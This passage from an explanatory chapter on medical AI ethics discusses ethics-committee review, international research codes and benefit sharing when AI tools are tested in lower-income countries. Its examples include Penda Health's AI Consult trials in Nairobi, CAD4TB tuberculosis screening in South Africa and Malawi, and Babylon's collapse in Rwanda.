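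Fees may also deter research. A charge of $100,000 could end a university project with a budget of $150,000 but would barely affect a large company. Hospitals can vary the fee by type of applicant and waive it for researchers who make their results and models free to use. They can also take more of the payment as a royalty, which is owed only if the product sells. Agreements with universities should include a clause that applies the commercial terms if the university later sells its model to a company, so that companies can't use universities to avoid the full fee.

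It is hard to estimate how many projects have been stopped by fees, because abandoned applications rarely leave a published record. Redhead and colleagues report that commentators from industry and universities in Britain complain that difficulty getting access to NHS data drives research investment abroad. The commentators ask for simpler procedures, so a hospital that charged a fee and answered within a month might attract more research than one that charged nothing and took two years.

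The remaining objection is that the benefits may not reach the hospitals that supply the images, because the ministry signs the contract and the royalty may go into the national budget. Even if the hospitals receive the money, the ministry can cut their ordinary funding by the same amount. Cambridge promised to reinvest its income from Sensyne in patient care, but that promise is too broad for patients to check easily.

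Variant Bio's partners help choose the organisations that receive the money it pledges, but normally can't receive it themselves. This useful safeguard helps keep the institution that signs the research agreement from also collecting the benefits. In the X-ray project, the royalty could go into a separate account for tuberculosis care in the districts that supplied the images. A committee that included former patients would decide how to spend it, and the hospitals would publish the payments alongside their ordinary budgets each year. Free screenings are harder to divert because patients receive them directly, but the contract should forbid clinics from charging patients for readings the clinic gets for free.

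## Reviewing the project and testing the tool on patients

Free use of a tuberculosis tool is useful only if the tool works on the patients it screens. To find out, the company has to test it on patients, and an ethics committee must normally approve the test first. Often a committee also decides whether hospitals may release the images used for training. An ethics committee may be the only body involved whose main duty is to patients, but it sees only part of a medical AI project.

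### What reaches a committee

Under the main US rules, called the Common Rule, a project counts as research if it is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It counts as research on people only if the team deals with them directly or uses private information that identifies them. De-identified X-rays fall outside that definition. Singapore has a similar rule, so no committee there reviewed the reuse of the Hanoi images.

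Quality improvement, in which a clinic changes something, such as how nurses record blood pressure, and measures whether its own care gets better, is also often exempt from ethics review. The exemption makes sense because needing approval for every new form would slow improvement, but it fits AI badly. A clinic that switches on an AI program for half its staff and compares them with the other half could call this quality improvement or a randomised trial, and patients' protection may depend on which name it picks.

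Private companies can also fall outside the rules. The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies fund or conduct, and separate rules cover companies testing drugs and medical devices they want approval to sell. A company outside both may never need a committee's review, and one founder in the voice audit had not heard of such committees.

No committee reviews the whole of the invented tuberculosis project. A committee in the hospitals' country considers whether to release the X-rays. The company's own country may not require a review, because the images arrive without names. Labelling is treated as employment, training as engineering and selling as trade. If the company tests the tool in a third country, a committee there reviews the trial but may never learn where the images came from. Both committees could do their jobs well without anyone asking whether the hospitals that supplied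 the images will be able to use the tool.

### Four codes and who must follow them

International codes go further than the law requires of most committees. The best known is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association (WMA) revised in 2024. WMA's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) compares the old and proposed texts side by side, with "participants" replacing "subjects" throughout. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), are more detailed. The TRUST Code aims to prevent ethics dumping. *A Value-Based Global Code of Conduct to Counter Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2019) reprints its 23 articles under its earlier name, the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings. WHO's 2021 guidance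 on AI for health sets out six principles, and its later guidance on models like those behind chatbots builds on them.

| Code | Community engagement | Fair benefit | Access after a trial | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | Before, during and after the research | Research on vulnerable groups must answer their needs, and they must stand to benefit | Sponsors arrange it in advance for participants who still need a treatment that worked | Researchers in countries whose law adopts it |
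| CIOMS guidelines (2016) | Early and sustained | Research in poor settings must respond to local needs | Sponsors make every effort to get the product to the community | Nobody directly |
| TRUST Code (2018) | From planning to feedback on results | Research must be locally relevant, with a benefit plan for biological materials | No rule on continued treatment | Applicants for EU research money |
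| WHO guidance on AI (2021) | Inclusive design | Inclusiveness and equity | No trial rule, but tools should be sustainable | Nobody directly |

The American Medical Association (2024) notes that many countries have written the Declaration into law, while the Common Rule contains no specific reference to it. The announcement of the CIOMS guidelines says committees "can use" them, so they are advice. The TRUST Code has more force because funding depends on it. Schroeder, who led the drafting, wrote that applicants to Horizon 2020 and later Horizon Europe would have to apply the code. TRUST (2018) lists other adopters, including research funders in the Netherlands, Poland and Estonia, two South African universities and the journal publisher Nature Portfolio. A company that pays for the X-ray project itself has to follow the code only if a partner insists.

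WHO's guidance seems to have had little effect on published research. Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 673 papers on hospital AI that touched on at least one of WHO's six principles. The papers discussed an average of 2.0 principles in depth both before and after the guidance came out. No first author worked in a low-income country. The review stops at December 2023 and leaves out papers that ignored all six principles, so we can't tell from it whether more researchers now raise ethics at all.

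The codes also don't fully cover X-rays. The TRUST Code's article on benefit sharing covers biological materials and associated information, such as genetic sequences, but not an archive of chest X-rays. Under a separate article, however, local researchers should share in data ownership and intellectual property. The Declaration's consent rules for stored data apply only if someone could identify the patient.

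The Declaration of Helsinki's rule on access after a trial was written for drugs. A person taking a new HIV medicine still needs it when the trial ends, but someone the tool has screened once doesn't need the software again. She may need her results and tuberculosis treatment. *Post-trial obligations in the Declaration of Helsinki 2013* (2016) distinguishes similar duties, access to care and access to information, in the Declaration's previous version. Future patients at the clinic do need the software, and the CIOMS guidelines serve them better because they refer to the whole community.

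### Why test there first

The best reason to test a tuberculosis tool in a lower-income country is that the disease is common there and radiologists are scarce. A trial in Boston would find few cases and provide little evidence of how well the tool works on lungs scarred by mining or earlier infection. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes* (2026), an article by a researcher in southern Africa, also argues for testing a tool in the rural and urban clinics that will use it, because it may miss more cases in one population than in another.

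Low costs and weak oversight are bad reasons to test a tool in a poorer country. Under Article 14 of the TRUST Code, researchers should not do anything there that a richer country would prohibit or severely restrict, except in specific local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries don't have. They must justify any exception publicly. If the tool is meant for screening migrants in rich countries, researchers could not justify an exception by citing the clinics' need.

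It is harder to decide what care the comparison group should get. Suppose the company compares 10,000 people who get the tool with 10,000 who get usual care, and 100 in each group have tuberculosis. Usual care means testing people who report symptoms, and it finds 40 of the 100. The other 60 go home untreated, while the tool at its low cut-off would have flagged 95. The Declaration generally requires researchers to compare a new method with the best proven one, and in a rich country a radiologist would read every scan.

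A health ministry can reply that its district clinics won't get a radiologist, so comparing the tool with one wouldn't help the ministry decide whether to buy it. That is a fair point if the trial takes nothing away from usual care and the ministry really wants the answer, but it is a poor excuse for a company that chose the country because its usual care is easy to beat.

The committee can also reduce the harm by requiring a laboratory test for everyone in the comparison group at the end of the trial, which would cost $100,000 at $10 a test. Testing everyone at the start would be safer, but it would remove the difference the trial is meant to measure. If the company only wants to know how accurate the tool is, it needs no comparison group and can give everyone both the X-ray and the laboratory test.

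### AI advice in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Penda built AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes, without names, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but may ignore the advice. Kakraba and colleagues used this project to argue that Kenyan patients were helping to train a foreign company's models.

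*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of the tool. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI selected 108 doctors, who graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions that Kakraba and colleagues cited, 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors, come from these grades. When staff phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

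OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and employed seven of its 18 authors. The grades are therefore less independent than they look, although the graders did not know what the study was testing.

Penda called the project quality improvement but still submitted it to a Kenyan ethics committee, which approved it. The health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County also approved it, and the national science commission gave it a research licence. The ethics committee decided that patients did not need to consent separately to this study, because Penda's general consent form already covered research on de-identified records. About 78% of eligible visits involved patients who had agreed to that form.

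The consent form controlled research use, while the tool was meant to review every visit. A patient who refused to sign could apparently keep her record out of the analysis, but not her notes away from the AI. The tool also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, logging warnings that nobody saw at the time. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of these visits ended with a problem that would have triggered a red warning. Those patients got the same care they would have had without the tool, but Penda reviewed the tool's red warnings during the first month and found them generally good. A committee should therefore ask who will check such a log during a study, and how soon anyone will act on it.

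A randomised trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, with 52 clinical officers using AI Consult and 51 working without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in its design or analysis. This time research assistants asked every patient for written consent and explained that clinicians might use AI. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) declined. The trial had already excluded people unwilling to take follow-up calls, so reluctance was probably more common than this, but the low refusal rate weakens the claim that asking for consent is impractical.

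The trial did not show that patients did better with AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures but does not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

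An expert panel did rate the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better. It also judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red warnings to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Failures were too rare for a trial of this size to settle the matter. With the usual statistical standards, the number of people needed in each group is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

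where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The Nairobi team planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 people in each group, plus extra because patients share clinicians. A fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told reporters that a meaningful answer would need about 139,000 people.

The X-ray company can avoid this problem by measuring how many people start tuberculosis treatment, which its tool affects more directly than deaths. If 0.4% of people start treatment under usual care and 0.95% do with the tool, the trial would need about 3,500 people per group, before the extra allowance for shared clinics. Showing that deaths fell from 10 to 8 in every 10,000 people would take about 350,000 per group.

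Penda's patients have kept access to the tool. In July 2026, a year after the trial, Michigan Public reported that a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, had recently checked a baby's heart because of a yellow alert from the tool and found a defect. The model costs about four cents a patient, and Penda can replace it with another company's. Penda's chief medical officer started the project after years of work on simpler prompts for clinicians, so nobody abroad had to persuade the clinics that they needed the tool.

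Access is limited to Penda's clinics, however, which are private, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to rural or public ones. Other providers can use the published instructions for the model, but must negotiate with Penda to use the whole system commercially. OpenAI gained useful publicity and evidence. It describes sending de-identified notes to the model for advice and does not mention training on them. Its standard terms for business customers exclude such training by default. On this evidence, the complaint about Penda concerns dependence on a foreign supplier.

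Kenya's medical device regulator had not approved AI Consult because it decided that the tool was outside its scope. The ethics committee and the trial's safety board were therefore responsible for more of the oversight than they would have been for a new drug.

### Reading chest X-rays in southern Africa

The closest match to the invented project is a South African study that Fehr and colleagues published in 2021. They took mobile X-ray units to a rural part of KwaZulu-Natal province and screened 9,914 people. A Dutch program, CAD4TB, scored each image, and anyone with symptoms or a score above a deliberately low cut-off gave sputum for a laboratory test. The team confirmed tuberculosis in 99 people, including 78 who had no symptoms and would have been missed if the team had tested only people who felt ill.

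The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether screening saved lives. People with low scores and no symptoms gave no sputum, so nobody knows how many cases the program missed among them. Fehr and colleagues concluded that each population needs a pilot to set its own cut-off.

In a randomised trial in Blantyre, Malawi, MacPherson and colleagues assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to usual care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a computer-read X-ray. Patients who went on to tuberculosis treatment typically started it after 11 days under usual care and after one day in the X-ray group. Few participants had tuberculosis, so the estimate is rough, but the trial measured an outcome that matters to patients and compared the tool with the care the clinic actually gave.

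South Africans have kept access to the software on a large scale. According to Gavi, a programme using AI-read X-rays had screened more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by late 2024. So the country where researchers tested the software got to use it, but we don't know whether the people whose X-rays trained it did, because commercial developers seldom publish a full list of their training images.

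Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that people screened in Tanzania and Zambia are not told that AI is used to assess their scans and have no formal way to ask for a human check. They infer this from the lack of any mention in deployment documents, and acknowledge that no systematic study has asked patients in the region what they understand. They want patients to be told about the AI, to have a right to human review, and to receive explanations suited to local languages and literacy.

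Clinics should tell patients that software is reading their X-rays, which a radiographer can do in one sentence. The right to a human reading is of limited use, because a district clinic may have nobody qualified to give one, and in KwaZulu-Natal a radiologist judged 19 of the 99 confirmed cases to be normal. A laboratory test would better serve a patient who doubts a clear result. Patients with a positive result already get one, so the people most at risk are those whom the software wrongly clears.

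### When the company fails

In 2016 the British company Babylon started Babyl, a phone-based medical service in Rwanda. Nurses and doctors gave the consultations, and Babylon planned to add its AI for sorting patients by urgency. The government signed a ten-year agreement with the company in 2020, and more than two million people registered. Babylon collapsed in 2023 and the Rwandan service closed.

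Patients in Rwanda lost access to Babylon's service. The company's failure is weak evidence about the quality of its AI, because the service relied mainly on staff and the losses were mostly outside Rwanda. But it shows that a long contract does not protect against a supplier's bankruptcy. To run the service without Babylon, Rwanda would have needed a copy of the software, control of the records and enough trained people.

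Researchers rarely plan for this. Only 6% of the papers that Ihaddouchen and colleagues reviewed discussed WHO's principle on responsive and sustainable AI in depth, and none of the 44 that developed a specific tool did. Penda has some protection because it can change models. A mobile clinic whose software works offline also has some protection, until the machine breaks or the licence runs out.

### Questions for the tuberculosis project

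Before a committee in the hospitals' country approves the release of the X-rays or a trial of the invented tool, it should ask the company:

1. Which committee will review each stage, including later trials abroad, and which stages will nobody review?
2. Why are you testing here, and would a committee in your own country accept the same plan?
3. What decision will the trial help the ministry make, and will it enrol enough people to settle it?
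4. What care will the comparison group get, and who will test and treat the people whom usual care misses?
5. What will staff tell patients about the AI, and what can a patient ask for if she doubts its result?
6. Who will set the cut-off, and on which local patients will you pilot it?
7. Will the trial take laboratory staff or radiographers away from other patients?
8. Who can stop the trial, and does that person depend on you for money?
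9. Who will pay to run and repair the tool for the five years after the trial, and who can run it if you go bankrupt?

If the company answers most of these questions well but has no budget for treating the cases it finds and no plan beyond the trial, the committee can approve the release of 20,000 images for a pilot. It can hold back the other 180,000 until the company has a signed agreement on treatment and a copy of the software is lodged with the ministry. It can also demand progress reports, and the trial's safety board can review results during the trial. Under the Declaration, a committee must have the right to monitor research, recommend changes, suspend the research and withdraw approval. If the tool is meant for migrants in rich countries and the company can't explain why it should be tested here, the committee should refuse.

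A committee can't fine the company, set the tool's price or review a trial in another country. It can send its decision and conditions to the committee there. Most medical journals will refuse to publish a trial that lacks ethical approval, but this has little effect on a company that doesn't want to publish. Withdrawing approval won't bring back images the company has already copied. The hospitals should write the committee's conditions into the contract before sharing any images, so that breaking the conditions ends the company's right to use the images.
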